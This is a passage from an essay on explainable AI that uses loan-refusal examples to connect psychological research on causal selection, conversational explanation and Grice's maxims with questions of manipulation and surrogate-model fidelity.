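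The measure also implies that in a conjunctive structure a cause looks weaker when the *other* cause is unusual. Earlier experiments had found this effect using a story in which Alex wins a board game if a coin lands heads and two dice total more than a certain number. Participants gave the coin less credit when the total had to exceed 11 than when it had to exceed 2. In Dan's case, if half of all applicants failed the address check instead of 2%, the strength of his missing account would rise from 0.412 to 0.70.

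### How well the measure fits

Experiments that compare only "almost always" with "almost never" can't show whether a formula predicts people's judgments at the probabilities in between. Morris and colleagues therefore varied the share of winning balls in each box from 10% to 100%, which gave 100 combinations, and collected about 50 ratings of each. They then tested 1,013 people on a disjunctive version of the game, in which either a green ball or a blue one was enough to win. Inflation and deflation both appeared again. A simplified version of the measure correlated with people's average ratings at .73 in the conjunctive game and .64 in the disjunctive one. An older measure, based on how much the green ball raised the probability of winning, did equally well in the first game but clearly worse in the second.

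One informative mismatch occurred when every ball in the first box was green, so that Joe was certain to draw one. The average rating (rescaled to run from 0 to 1) fell to 0.27, although the trend across the other settings predicted at least 0.41. People evidently treat a certain event differently from a very common one. For a related reason, Woodward uses dry leaves instead of the usual oxygen example of a normal cause in *What Explains Causal Selection?*, citing an experiment in which people did not count a factor that was always present as a cause. Oxygen is therefore an extreme case, and people may judge a feature that 60% or even 90% of applicants share differently.

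The other mismatch is in the disjunctive game, where people gave the green ball slightly less credit when blue balls were more common. Icard and colleagues' measure predicts no such effect.

Quillien and Lucas (2023), in *Counterfactuals and the Logic of Causal Selection*, offer a rival account. They propose that people imagine alternatives that are both likely in general and similar to what actually happened, and then judge a cause by how strongly it correlates with the effect across those alternatives. If Dan's alternatives depend only on how common each problem is, the two accounts compare as follows:

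| Lender's rule | Measure | Failed address check | No account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses people with both problems | Necessity and sufficiency | 0.992 | 0.412 |
| Refuses people with both problems | Correlation | 0.77 | 0.09 |
| Refuses people with either problem | Necessity and sufficiency | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| Refuses people with either problem | Correlation | 0.11 | 0.98 |

Both accounts predict the reversal, but the correlation handles the two mismatches better. A factor that never varies can't correlate with anything, and under the second rule the figure for the failed check would rise from 0.11 to 0.21 if only 30% of applicants had no account. Quillien and Lucas found that data from past studies barely distinguished their account from some of its rivals, but that four new experiments favoured it. *Assessing alternative models of counterfactual reasoning* (2026) introduced another model,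 which performed as well as the leading ones in a situation where causes made their effects more likely without guaranteeing them. It may also matter that explanation is a conversation, since Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, derive effects of norms from what a speaker is trying to tell a listener.

All these models start with single causes, but a lender can cite two problems together. Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Plural Causes*, found that people judge a pair of causes as a unit rather than simply combining their judgements of each cause. They extend the correlation measure to pairs. On this measure, "a failed address check and no account" scores 1 if the lender refuses only people with both problems. If it refuses anyone with either problem, the pair scores 0.09, less than either problem alone.

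Konuk and colleagues also found that people explaining losses preferred the rarer cause even where a disjunctive structure should have led them to the more common one. This may limit the reversal, and it may apply to Dan, for whom a refusal is a loss. However, some of Icard and colleagues' stories about broken rules ended badly, one with a bridge collapsing, and the size of the deflation did not differ significantly between stories. It is therefore less certain that people would cite Dan's missing account under the second rule than that they would cite his failed address check under the first.

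### Should an explanation always include the abnormal feature?

Molnar's simpler rule for software, in *Human-friendly Explanations*, is that an explanation should include any feature that was abnormal in any sense and influenced the prediction, even if normal features had just as much influence.

Molnar supports this with an example from Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko. Students pass a course after giving a presentation, unless the teacher asks additional questions they can't answer. One student hasn't studied and has only a 10% chance of answering correctly. The teacher questions him, and he fails. If the teacher questions 95 students in 100, Molnar would say the student failed because he didn't study, but if the teacher questions only 2 in 100, Molnar thinks the better explanation is that the teacher questioned him.

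The course has a conjunctive structure, since a student fails only if the teacher asks questions and the student can't answer them. Icard and colleagues' measure ranks the two causes as Molnar does in both cases. With the teacher who rarely asks, the questions score 0.998 and the inability to answer scores 0.118. With the teacher who usually asks, the inability to answer scores only slightly higher than the questions, 0.955 to 0.905, because this student's failure to answer was almost as predictable as the questions. Molnar seems much more certain than that about the teacher who usually asks, possibly because he is comparing the student with classmates who did study. If only 20% of the class would have been unable to answer, the inability to answer scores 0.990 and the questions score 0.240.

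Another possible reason is that students are supposed to study, while teachers are free to ask questions. That norm could also change the verdict on the second teacher. People who read about professors who always took pens against the rules still picked the professor as the cause. They might likewise say that the student failed because he didn't study, even if the teacher rarely asks questions.

Molnar's other example is an expensive house with two balconies. The balconies may add no more to the predicted price than the size of the house does, but he thinks they might be the best explanation because few houses have two. Whether people would agree may depend on what "expensive" means. Suppose a similar but smaller house without the balconies would cost 350,000, and the owner calls anything over 400,000 expensive. If the balconies and the extra space add 30,000 each, the house is expensive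 only because it has both, and people should favour the balconies. If they add 60,000 each, either would have been enough, and people should favour the size. Ranking the two features by their contribution to the price would produce a tie in both cases.

Ranking by Shapley values captures part of this pattern if the reference is the whole population. When the lender refuses only applicants with both problems, Dan's failed address check gets 0.784 and his missing account 0.204, measured against all applicants. The rare problem ranks first, as it does for people. If either problem is enough for refusal, each gets 0.196, whereas people tend to prefer the common one. Against a single applicant who has neither problem, each gets 0.5 under both rules, so rarity has no effect.

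Merrick and Taly consider it a flaw that rarity influences these values. In a variant of their removal-company example, the model recommends only men who are good lifters. 90% of the applicants are men and 50% are good lifters. For a man who can lift, a common version of the method gives 0.05 to his sex and 0.45 to his lifting, although the model requires both equally. Merrick and Taly are right that these numbers misrepresent how the model treats its two inputs. Yet people who had to name one reason for the recommendation would probably also name the lifting. An auditor looking for discrimination needs to see that the model requires applicants to be male. Both the method and the human habit of singling out the unusual cause understate this requirement, because most applicants are men.

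Molnar's advice also has a problem when a model has many features. Suppose a model uses 200 independent features and, for each feature, 2% of people have a rare value. The average person has four rare values, and about 2% of people have none. If each of these values had some small influence on the prediction, an explanation that included them all would often exceed Molnar's limit of one to three reasons. He would need to say how much influence a rare value must have to be included.

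More seriously, following people's preferences can leave Dan worse off. If the lender refuses anyone with either problem, the measure favours citing the missing account. Dan might then open an account, apply again and be refused because of his address. Molnar's rule would at least add the failed check to the letter. If the lender refused only applicants with both problems, one reason would be enough, because fixing either problem would get Dan the loan. Woodward points out more generally that people's habits of selecting causes often serve sensible goals, such as finding the best place to intervene, but don't always match those goals.

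### Who decides what is normal?

A program that looks for abnormal features needs a population to count them in. It will usually use its training data, which may be several years old or cover only people the lender gave loans to.

Suppose that Dan lives on a new housing estate that the address database doesn't yet cover, so failing the check is ordinary there and 80% of applicants do. If refusal takes both problems, the strengths calculated for the estate are 0.68 for the failed check and 0.88 for the missing account, the opposite order to that for the lender's applicants as a whole. Each answer is correct for its own population. Dan would probably find the missing account the more natural explanation, while the lender's staff, who see applications from everywhere, would find the failed check more striking. The local figures would also hide the gap in the database, which is useful to know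 about.

Frequencies can't show which features violate a rule. If the bank requires people to open an account before they apply, the 60% of applicants who haven't done so are breaking a rule, and the more common problem becomes abnormal in the sense of breaking a rule. Someone would have to write that requirement into the program and decide whose rules count, since people who disagree about rules can disagree about causes, as they did about abortion and euthanasia. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) treats the structure of causes as an objective feature of a system, but allows social rules and moral norms to shape what is normal. On that view, a judgement about what caused an event depends partly on objective facts and partly on values.

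Woodward disagrees with part of this. He argues that norms influence which causes people pick out, but that which factors are causes is still an objective matter. In his example, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her rock is the cause and Billy's isn't, however often either of them throws rocks. Similarly, Dan's lender has some choice about which of his problems to stress, but it may not cite a feature that its model didn't use.

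### The normal case as a default foil

Miller suggests that the normal case can serve as the foil when the person asking doesn't name one. This default is convenient for software, which can compare a prediction with the typical one and report the differences. In Ana's case, it would report her missed payments first.

The default works less well when refusal is the normal outcome. If a lender turns down seven applicants in ten, the typical applicant doesn't get a loan either, so comparing Ana with that person can't show why she was refused rather than approved, which she would still want to know. Besch and Gerstenberg found that people's prior expectations were a poor guide to the foil, which is another reason for caution.

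Miller's observation that people mostly ask about events that surprise them could also help a system decide when to offer an explanation. Harding and colleagues describe a similar proposal by the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors, who held that a fact calls for explanation if the person had considered it improbable before learning it, and that a good explanation supplies information that would have made it less surprising. A system could therefore explain its rarer predictions without waiting for a question. But the predictions that are rare for the system may not be the ones that surprise the user. Ana may be astonished by a refusal that is routine for the lender, and someone who expected a refusal may still want reasons to contest it.

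### Abnormal causes and general ones

Molnar, who ranks abnormal causes above general ones, gives "The house is expensive because it is big" as an example of a good general explanation. He would measure generality by *support*, the share of all cases to which the explanation applies. By that standard "no account", which applies to 60% of applicants, is much more general than "failed the address check", which applies to 2%.

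Quillien and Lucas use a different idea of generality. They note that many researchers think people try to select causes that would lead to the same effect in other circumstances. Oxygen is everywhere, but it does badly by this standard because most places with oxygen aren't on fire. A rare cause can do well. If Dan's lender refuses only people with both problems, 60% of those who fail the address check are refused, compared with 2% of those who have no account. The failed address check, which is the abnormal cause, is then more general in the sense that helps people predict what will happen next time.

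If the lender refuses people with either problem, each problem always leads to refusal, so the two are equally reliable. But about 99% of the people it refuses have no account, while only 3% failed the check. The experiments on disjunctive structures suggest that people would usually cite the missing account here, which also has higher support. Molnar's rule of preferring abnormal causes to general ones therefore suits conjunctive structures, and a program would have to work out how the causes combine before applying it.

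## Why is explaining a social act, and can a machine take part in it?

Dan already knows that he has no account with the bank. He may not know that this counted against him, and he probably doesn't know that he failed the address check. These differences determine what he would learn from an explanation, but the rules for choosing causes by their strength don't account for them. Denis Hilton, one of the psychologists behind the abnormal conditions model, noted that, grammatically, someone explains something *to someone*. People can work out a cause alone, but they can only explain it to a listener. Miller drew heavily on Hilton for his fourth finding, that explanations are social.

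### Closing a gap in someone's knowledge

Hilton's conversational model divides explanation into two stages. The explainer first diagnoses the cause of an event, then presents it by finding and closing the gap in the explainee's knowledge that makes the event puzzling. An explainer can diagnose the cause correctly and still fail at the second stage by answering a question the explainee didn't ask.

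Hilton (1991), in *A conversational model of causal explanation*, separates explaining an event from describing a disposition, which are easy to confuse. Suppose that Paul helps almost everyone and almost everyone helps Linda, but Paul had hardly ever helped her until today. When asked for the cause, people mostly point to something about the occasion, which explains the event. They would probably still call Paul a helpful person, but that describes his disposition. "You are a high-risk customer" also describes a disposition, and it doesn't tell Ana what went wrong with her application.

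In Hilton's view, the second stage follows the rules of any cooperative conversation. He takes these from the philosopher Paul Grice, who grouped them under four maxims:

| Maxim | What it asks of a speaker | A good answer to Ana | A bad answer to Ana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Say only what you believe and have evidence for | "Your two missed payments took 12 points off your score." | "You are careless with money." |
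| Quantity | Say as much as the purpose requires, and no more | "You scored 3 and needed 10. You lost 12 points for missed payments and 6 for loans." | "Your score was too low." |
| Relation | Be relevant | "Ben has no loans and has lived at his address for longer." | "You missed two payments." |
| Manner | Be clear, brief and orderly | "Without your three loans, you would have scored 9." | "Adverse bureau attributes exceeded tolerance." |

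The answers about relation suppose that Ana asked why the lender approved Ben and refused her. Ben missed two payments as well. (A real lender presumably couldn't discuss Ben's loans with her, which is one reason to use averages or invented applicants as foils.)

Speakers can also break a maxim on purpose and rely on the listener to notice. Someone who answers a question about dinner with "Well, it was certainly healthy" probably didn't enjoy it. A letter that praised Ana's years at her address and mentioned nothing else would work similarly. Miller adds that the maxims also apply to pictures, so a chart of every feature can break the maxim of quantity as easily as a long letter.

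### Citing what the listener doesn't know

Slugoski, Lalljee and colleagues (1993), in *Attribution in conversational context*, tested whether people follow these rules when they explain. As Miller describes it, participants read a police report about George, who faced an assault charge after a school fight. The report covered George and the circumstances of the fight. Each participant then told a partner, who was actually a researcher, why George had attacked the other person. Some believed that the partner already knew about George, some that the partner knew about the circumstances, and some that the partner knew about neither. Participants tended to cite an abnormal factor that they thought the partner didn't know about.

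A second experiment replicated this and found that people changed their explanation of the same event depending on what the enquirer knew. Slugoski and colleagues also found that high self-monitors, roughly people who closely watch and adjust the impression they make, didn't tailor their explanations more than others did, and if anything tailored them less. This contradicted a prediction from some earlier work and suggests that tailoring is an ordinary habit of conversation rather than a special social skill. But the researchers told participants what their partner knew, whereas a lender would have to ask Ana or guess.

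People also adjust their explanations to what they think the listener cares about. In *Telling what they want to know*, college students explained cases of mass murder on a questionnaire that identified the researcher as either a social scientist or a personality psychologist. The students chose causes that fit the researcher's interests.

### Explanation relative to what someone knows

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl made the listener's knowledge part of a formal definition. It starts from an *epistemic state*, the set of all the situations that the explainee considers possible. In the version that Harding and colleagues set out, a fact or set of facts X explains an event to that person if it meets four conditions:

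1. The event happens in every situation she considers possible, which means that she already knows it happened.
2. In every one of those situations where X is true, X is a cause of the event.
3. No smaller part of X meets the second condition.
4. X is false in at least one of those situations, so she can learn something from hearing it.

Suppose Dan opened an account last week. He knows that the lender refuses anyone who failed the address check or whose account isn't registered, but he doesn't know whether either applies to him. When the lender refuses him, he can infer only that he failed the check, his account isn't registered, or both. Telling him "You failed the address check" then meets all four conditions. But if Dan has already found out that the lender registered his account, he can work out that he failed the check, so the same sentence breaks the fourth condition and explains nothing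 to him.

The definition fits Ana's case less well. She knows her income, payments, loans and address, but not the rule. "You missed two payments" breaks the fourth condition because she already knows it. It also breaks the second if, for all she knows, the lender ignores missed payments. Yet most people would call it an explanation. Harding and colleagues make a similar objection with a thatched house that burns down during a drought. If a neighbour knows about the thatch and the drought, but not which of them causes fires, the definition excludes "because the roof was thatched" even when the thatch was the only cause.

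Halpern and Pearl also allow explanations that describe the causal model itself, so the lender could tell Ana that the rule subtracts six points for each missed payment. But she could learn dozens of such facts about the rule, and the four conditions don't rank them by how useful they are to her.

### The explanation that helps most

Harding and colleagues start from the same epistemic state but add a speaker, and they judge an explanation by what the listener can do with it. They build on the rational speech acts framework, a family of models in which speakers and listeners reason about one another. Their account works in four steps:

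1. A *literal listener* hears "because X" and discards every situation in which X isn't a cause of the event. The relative probabilities of the remaining situations stay the same.
2. He has a decision to make, and picks the action with the highest expected reward given what he now believes.
3. The speaker, who knows the real situation, predicts what he would do after each thing she could say. She chooses the statement that brings him the most reward, less the cost of producing and understanding it.
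4. A *pragmatic listener* knows that she chooses in this way, so he also learns from what she leaves out.

The goodness of an explanation is the reward that the pragmatic listener can expect with it, minus the reward he could expect without it:

goodness = Σ P(a | m) R(a) − Σ P(a) R(a)

Here P(a | m) is the probability that the listener takes action a after hearing explanation m, P(a) is the probability that he would have taken it without the explanation, and R(a) is the reward it brings in the real situation. If the result is negative, the speaker should not have given the explanation.

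In one example, Bob arrives late and finds Charlie cross with him. Bob knows his lateness is a cause, but he also forgot Charlie's birthday last week and wonders whether that is also a cause. The right apology is worth 1 to him and the wrong one is worth −1. Alice has time to give him one reason before Charlie comes back, and says, "Because you were late."

If Bob took Alice's explanation literally, he would learn nothing and could still only guess which apology to make, with an expected reward of 0. But Alice would have mentioned the birthday if it had mattered, so Bob can apologize for his lateness alone and get a reward of 1. The goodness of her explanation is therefore 1, although it cites a cause that he already knew and so fails Halpern and Pearl's fourth condition.

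Suppose Ana received a letter that named only her missed payments. If she concluded that her loans didn't count, she would be reasoning as Bob does. But if a program had chosen that reason only because it had the largest number, her conclusion would be false, even though what the letter said was true.

### Deriving the choice between normal and abnormal causes

Often the speaker doesn't know what decision the listener faces. Harding and colleagues suggest that she then imagines him playing a *manipulation game*. In this game, all the causes are reset at random, the listener picks one to change, and he scores a point if the change would alter the outcome. The speaker cites the cause that would earn him the most points on average.

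With two independent causes, the scores are easy to work out. If the outcome needs both, changing one makes a difference only when the other is present. If either is enough, changing one makes a difference only when the other is absent. At Dan's lender, where 2% of applicants fail the address check and 60% have no account, the scores are:

| Lender's rule | Changing the result of the address check | Changing whether there is an account |
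|---|---|---|
| Refuses people with both problems | 0.60 | 0.02 |
| Refuses people with either problem | 0.40 | 0.98 |

The speaker should cite the failed check under the first rule and the missing account under the second. Icard and colleagues found this pattern in people's judgements, and here it follows from assuming that speakers try to be useful to somebody whose plans they don't know.

The game doesn't describe Dan's position, because it averages over applicants in general and awards points for causing refusals as well as for preventing them. Dan has both problems and wants a loan, so under the second rule the most helpful explanation names both. Harding and colleagues similarly conclude that a man whose two roommates have both been drinking his milk should hear both names, unless the longer answer is too much trouble to give. People's habit of citing the one common cause may therefore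 suit a speaker with no particular listener in mind better than it suits a lender writing to Dan.

### A test of the account

In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues tested this idea on 590 people with an invented game show. A blue switch comes on 80% of the time and an orange one 20% of the time. In some versions a team wins a point when both switches are on, in others when at least one is, and in further versions the team loses a point instead. Both switches come on in the first round. A teammate who doesn't know how often each one comes on asks why they scored, and will then adjust one switch for the next round. The participant can cite the blue switch, cite the orange switch, or answer that both explanations are equally good.

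The teammate's options also varied. These are the chances of winning the next round when one switch is enough:

| What the teammate can do to one switch | Adjusts orange (rare) | Adjusts blue (common) |
|---|---|---|
| Turn it on | 100% | 100% |
| Raise its chance by 20 percentage points | 88% | 100% |
| Set its chance to 90% | 98% | 92% |

If people always preferred the common cause in a disjunctive structure, they would cite the blue switch in all three cases. If they tried to be useful, they would have no preference in the first case, cite blue in the second and cite orange in the third. Kirfel and colleagues report that explanations followed the best adjustment, including when neither switch was better. Across all 12 conditions, a model that weighed usefulness against accuracy correlated with people's choices at .81, compared with .61 for usefulness alone and .47 for accuracy alone.

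Both switches had been on, so the researchers counted "equally good" as the accurate answer. Participants chose it more often when explaining than when deciding which switch they would adjust themselves. In one losing version, they tended to adjust the blue switch but most often expressed no preference between the explanations for their teammate.

The design may have encouraged people to think about usefulness, since everyone decided which switch to adjust just before they had to explain. They also couldn't answer "because both switches came on", which many would probably have preferred to any of the options.

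Listeners can also draw inferences from which cause a speaker cites. Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg, in *Learning from explanations*, argue that a listener can learn from "E because C" how normal C is, as well as that it caused E. Similarly, if Dan knows that few people fail the address check and hears it cited, he may infer that the lender refuses only people with both problems. He would draw the same inference if a program had picked the reason by some other method, and he could be wrong.

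### Programs that hold a conversation

Early expert systems, which drew conclusions from stored rules, explained a conclusion by showing an edited trace of its proof. According to Gilbert's *Explanation and dialogue*, the traces helped people debug the rules but had limited value for most users. Researchers then began to build dialogues in which the user and the system could negotiate what the explanation was about.

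Miller thinks conversation was taken more seriously in these older programs than in most of the machine-learning work he surveyed. One of them, Cawsey's EDGE, kept a model of the user's knowledge and expertise. It asked questions such as whether the user knew a certain term, and revised the model when the user asked for clarification. Moore and Paris's system also represented the effect each statement could have on the hearer, which helped it recover from misunderstandings. The evaluation of EDGE was anecdotal and involved only a small group.

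Douglas Walton, who developed formal models of dialogue, studied how to tell when an explanation is finished. People may claim to understand an explanation when they don't, so Walton has the explainer test them with new questions. For example, the lender might ask Ana whether she would have got the loan if she had no existing loans (she would not). He also includes a rule for stopping on practical grounds, in case she keeps asking for another explanation. Arioua and Croitoru's formal version records what each party has claimed and understood, and lets them switch between explanation and argument. Ana would need to switch to argument if she denied having missed a payment, because the lender would then have to produce evidence before explaining anything further.

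For *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Prashan Madumal and colleagues, including Miller, coded transcripts of 398 explanation dialogues and turned the recurring moves into a protocol. The explainee can ask a follow-up question, confirm that she has understood, or challenge a claim, which starts an argument within the explanation. They then compared the protocol with 101 dialogues between people and a software agent and found that it matched them closely. This match doesn't show that the explainees understood more.

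Some later systems let people question a model directly. Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach's Glass-Box (2018) is a voice assistant that explains loan decisions with counterfactuals, which users can adapt to the features that interest them. This gives applicants some of the choice that Barocas and colleagues didn't want to leave to lenders. TalkToModel, by Dylan Slack and colleagues (2023), uses a language model to translate typed questions into commands, which other software runs on the model being explained. In their evaluation, 73% of healthcare workers agreed that they would use it over a point-and-click system, and 85% of machine-learning professionals found it easier to use. These figures measure preference and ease of use, not how much people learned from the system.

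Tekkesinoglu and Kunze similarly gave their language model a table of results so it wouldn't have to invent facts about the classifier. Their prompt included a sample conversation and told the model to be social, causal, selective and contrastive. Under "social" they include thanking the user, sounding warm and showing empathy. They also summarize Grice's maxim of manner as "say it nicely", which is close to Miller's own wording, but Grice meant being clear, brief and orderly. A curt letter that corrects Ana's only mistaken belief would be social in Hilton's sense, whereas a warm one that ignores what she already knows would not.

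Conversation may also make people too willing to follow a model. Gaole He and colleagues (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared a chat interface with a dashboard of explanations in a study of 306 people. Those who used the chat understood the system better and trusted it more. But users of both interfaces over-relied on the system, accepting its advice when it was wrong, and conversations powered by language-model agents made this worse. The researchers suggest that people had an illusion of explanatory depth, meaning they felt they understood more than they did. Walton's examination could expose that illusion, though few people would want their lender to test them.

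### What a program knows, remembers and answers for

A program can partly predict what a listener would do with an explanation. In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Besch and colleagues had 50 people write 1,200 messages to guide a partner, who could see only the area nearby, to hidden treasure on 24 maps. A language model turned each message into guidance for a simulated player, and the researchers scored the message by how often the player found the treasure, how short its route was and how often it had to consult the message again. People rated the higher-scoring messages as more helpful, and 150 other people took shorter routes when given those messages. A message's length alone hardly predicted its rating.

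These were instructions rather than answers to why-questions, and the researchers knew exactly what the listener wanted. Still, a lender could use the same approach to test drafts of Ana's letter on a simulated applicant, and discard any draft that led the applicant to pay off her loans and reapply with a score of 9.

Such a simulation needs to start from what Ana believes, so the program would have to ask her. Chakraborti and colleagues, who work on explaining plans, compare the system's model with the user's and look for something like the smallest set of changes that would reconcile them. If Ana thought the lender ignored existing loans but had everything else right, one correction would be enough. Memory is less of a problem, because a program can keep a complete record of the exchange if its designers provide for one. Miller treats a record of what has already been explained as a simple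 model of the listener.

It is harder to see how a program could answer for what it tells her. A clerk who tells Ana that she missed two payments vouches for the claim, and she can hold him to it. Speakers use wording to show how far they vouch for something. In an example from Bertram Malle and colleagues, "She went back in because the key is in the house" suggests that the speaker agrees about the key, whereas "because she thinks the key is in the house" leaves this open. "You missed two payments" and "Our records show two missed payments" differ in the same way. A program can produce either sentence and store it as a commitment, but it can't compensate Ana if the sentence is false, so the lender has to stand behind it. (Whether a language model's account of its own workings is true is a further question.)

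### Does tailoring permit manipulation?

A lender that knows what Ana believes and wants can use this knowledge to steer her. Harding and colleagues assume a perfectly cooperative speaker with no goals of her own, and note that future work could drop the assumption. This would take only a small change to the third step of their account, so that the speaker chooses the statement that brings the most reward to *herself*. Everything she says can still be true. Suppose Dan's lender refuses anyone with either problem and earns fees from accounts. It can mention only his missing account, collect fees once he opens one, and then refuse him again for the other problem.

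*Do as I explain* opens with a milder case of an explanation that serves the person who gives it. A car owner plans to sell soon and wants to pay for only one repair. Worn spark plugs and a damaged timing belt could each stop the engine from starting, but the plugs do so far more often. Kirfel and colleagues point out that it is in the owner's interest to mention only the plugs to the mechanic. The mechanic loses nothing by this.

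As defenders of tailoring can point out, a standard letter wouldn't solve the problem, because somebody still has to choose which reasons go into it. But a regulator can check a standard letter by reading it once, while a thousand tailored letters might each be defensible and still push people in the same direction.

A better reply is that Hilton's model calls for tailoring an explanation to what the explainee knows and asks, not to what the explainer wants her to do. But both kinds of tailoring can produce the same letter, so Ana couldn't tell from reading it which kind the lender had used. The lender could make abuse easier to detect by giving everyone a complete list of reasons and letting the program tailor only the order, wording and amount of detail. An auditor could then compare what the program emphasized to different people with the same record.

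People also protect themselves to some extent by discounting what interested parties tell them, and Miller expects users who distrust a system to distrust its explanations too. In an experiment by Dodd and Bradshaw, people judged the causes of a car accident from an account by either the driver or a neutral bystander. They trusted the bystander more and remembered false assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, even when they had seen the correct facts beforehand. They didn't do this with the driver's account. If Ana takes the lender's chat program for a neutral party, she may be less guarded with it than with the lender's staff.

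## Must a good explanation be true?

A lender that lied to Ana would break Grice's maxim of quality, no matter how well the lie answered her question. Miller endorses the maxim, but neither he nor Molnar treats truth as the main thing that makes an explanation good.

Miller holds that truth is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. He points out that the faulty seals were only a likely cause of the Challenger explosion, whereas the oxygen in the atmosphere was a known one. The seals are still the better explanation because everyone takes the oxygen for granted. But his truth requirement is weaker than it sounds, because a footnote defines "truth conditions" as facts that are true or that the explainee considers likely. A false statement would therefore qualify if the explainee already believed it.

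Molnar ranks truth below selection, contrast and the social side of an explanation. His entry on truthfulness in *Human-friendly Explanations* mixes two ideas. He wants an explanation to predict the event as truthfully as possible, which he calls fidelity, but he tests whether the explanation holds in other cases. If a second balcony raises the price of one house, it should raise the price of similar houses. This test is closer to generality. A model could add 30,000 for a second balcony on one house and nothing for the same balcony on the house next door, and an explanation that cited the balcony would still be right about the first price.

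Miller concedes that explainers who want trust may rank simplicity, generality and agreement with prior beliefs as highly as likelihood, or even higher. He takes the idea of likelihood from cases where the explainer has to guess at the cause, as investigators did with the shuttle. Ana's lender doesn't have to guess, because it has the rule, so an explanation that it knows to be "less likely" is false.

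### Why "probabilities probably don't matter"

In his third finding, Miller distinguishes how likely an explanation is to be true from the use of probabilities within it. He thinks both matter less than one might expect.

Miller uses an example from Josephson and Josephson to argue against citing probabilities in explanations. Someone draws a ball from a bag that holds only red balls and asks why the ball is red. "Because all the balls in the bag are red" is a poor answer, since the other balls didn't make this one red. "Because somebody painted it" is better. But the bag's contents do explain why a red ball came out of the bag, because they caused that. Miller also gives the example of a student who asks why she got only 50% on an exam. Telling her that most students scored about 50% won't satisfy her. Telling her why most students did so is better, and telling her what was wrong with her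 own answers is better still.

A lender that turns down seven in ten applicants could make the same mistake by telling Ana, "We refuse most people." That explains why an applicant picked at random would probably be refused, but not why Ana was.

Leddo and colleagues asked people to rate how likely various factors were to have caused Fred to go to a restaurant. Participants rated "Fred was hungry and had money in his pocket" as more likely than "Fred was hungry". That can't be right, because two things are never more probable together than either is alone. Participants seem to have judged an explanation's probability by its quality. John McClure's studies similarly found that people tend to judge explanations by how useful and relevant they are.

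Most of Lombrozo's participants gave up the simple diagnosis once she told them how many aliens had both of the other diseases, so their preference for simplicity doesn't show that people are content with improbable explanations.

### True of the model, true of the world, believed

When a lender explains a prediction, three things can go right or wrong separately. Suppose it gives Ana one of these two reasons:

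| | "You have lived at your address for only five years" | "Your income is irregular" |
|---|---|---|
| Is it true of the model? | Yes | No |
| Is it true of the world? | No | Yes |
| Does Ana believe it? | No | Yes |

Ana's five years did lower her score by a point relative to the average applicant's. But suppose past borrowers who had moved recently defaulted more often only because many of them had moved after losing their jobs. Then a recent move doesn't itself make anyone less able to repay. Ana, who moved for a better job, finds the reason absurd, although it correctly describes what the lender did.

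The rule has no feature for irregular income, so the second reason is false as an explanation of why the loan was refused. But irregular earnings may well make loans harder to repay, and if Ana works freelance, she will probably find the reason convincing. She might then spend a year looking for a salaried job that pays the same 40,000, and raise her score only by the one point she would get for staying put.

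Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, calls the first kind of question "model-model", because it is about how well an explanation represents a model, and the second "model-world", because it is about how well the model represents the thing it predicts. Some people care mainly about the second. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, note that scientists may use a neural network to find structure in their data without caring much how the network works. An equation they extract with its help can be right about the physics even if the network never used that equation. Ana needs to know about the model to find out what the lender did, and about the world to argue that the lender shouldn't have done it.

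### How researchers measure fidelity

Fidelity is about the model only. For a surrogate model, researchers usually measure it as a rate of agreement:

agreement = cases where the surrogate and the model give the same output ÷ all cases tested

(If the output is a number, they can measure the average gap between the two outputs instead.)

Suppose someone replaces the lender's rule with a surrogate that refuses anyone with two or more missed payments. The surrogate agrees with the rule about Ana and the average applicant but not about Ben, who missed two payments and got the loan. It therefore agrees on two of the three cases, or 67%. Real tests use many more cases. In one comparison Sullivan cites, the best method came close to 85% agreement with the original model, and LIME often did worse.

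Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, explains that people should worry even when 90% of explanations are correct, because somebody who receives a single explanation can't tell whether it is among the 10% that are wrong.

A surrogate can also match a model's outputs while using different features. Rudin's example is a model that predicts whether a person will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data she has seen, so a surrogate could predict the model's outputs fairly well with a rule about race. The resulting explanation, "This person is predicted to be arrested because they are black", would misdescribe the model. Rudin thinks the news organization ProPublica made this mistake about COMPAS, a commercial risk score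 that American courts use. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's scores, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin argues that COMPAS may not depend on race beyond the correlation between race and the features it uses.

Changing a single feature in the original model's input can reveal this kind of error. A surrogate might predict the lender's decisions perfectly from postcodes, because people with similar finances happen to live near one another. Ana might conclude that she should move. Her new postcode would change the surrogate's prediction, but the lender's rule ignores postcodes. Moving would only reset her years at her address to zero, lowering her score from 3 to −2.

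For the lender's rule, anyone can check an explanation against the formula, but for a large neural network there is usually no such standard. Schuster and Boge call this the ground-truth problem. They suggest looking for robustness, meaning that different methods give the same explanation in comparable contexts. Because all the methods could share an error, Schuster and Boge also require each method to explain related cases consistently. This is sensible, provided that comparable contexts have the same foil, since two correct explanations of Ana's refusal can differ when their foils differ.

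### Approximations that work within limits

In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2019), Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter compare surrogate models with the simplified models that scientists use. Schools teach Newton's physics and engineers rely on it, although it fails at very large and very small scales. Satellite navigation, for instance, has to correct for relativity. An engineer who knows those limits can use Newton's physics safely. Similarly, a surrogate fitted to the cases around Ana may be accurate for applicants like her but badly wrong about others.

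Mittelstadt and his co-authors borrow a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse. Some properties of a scientific model are known to match the thing it represents, some are known not to match, and for others nobody knows. People can rely on a surrogate only if they can tell which of its properties fall into which group. The three authors argue that developers of explanation methods have mostly avoided finding this out.

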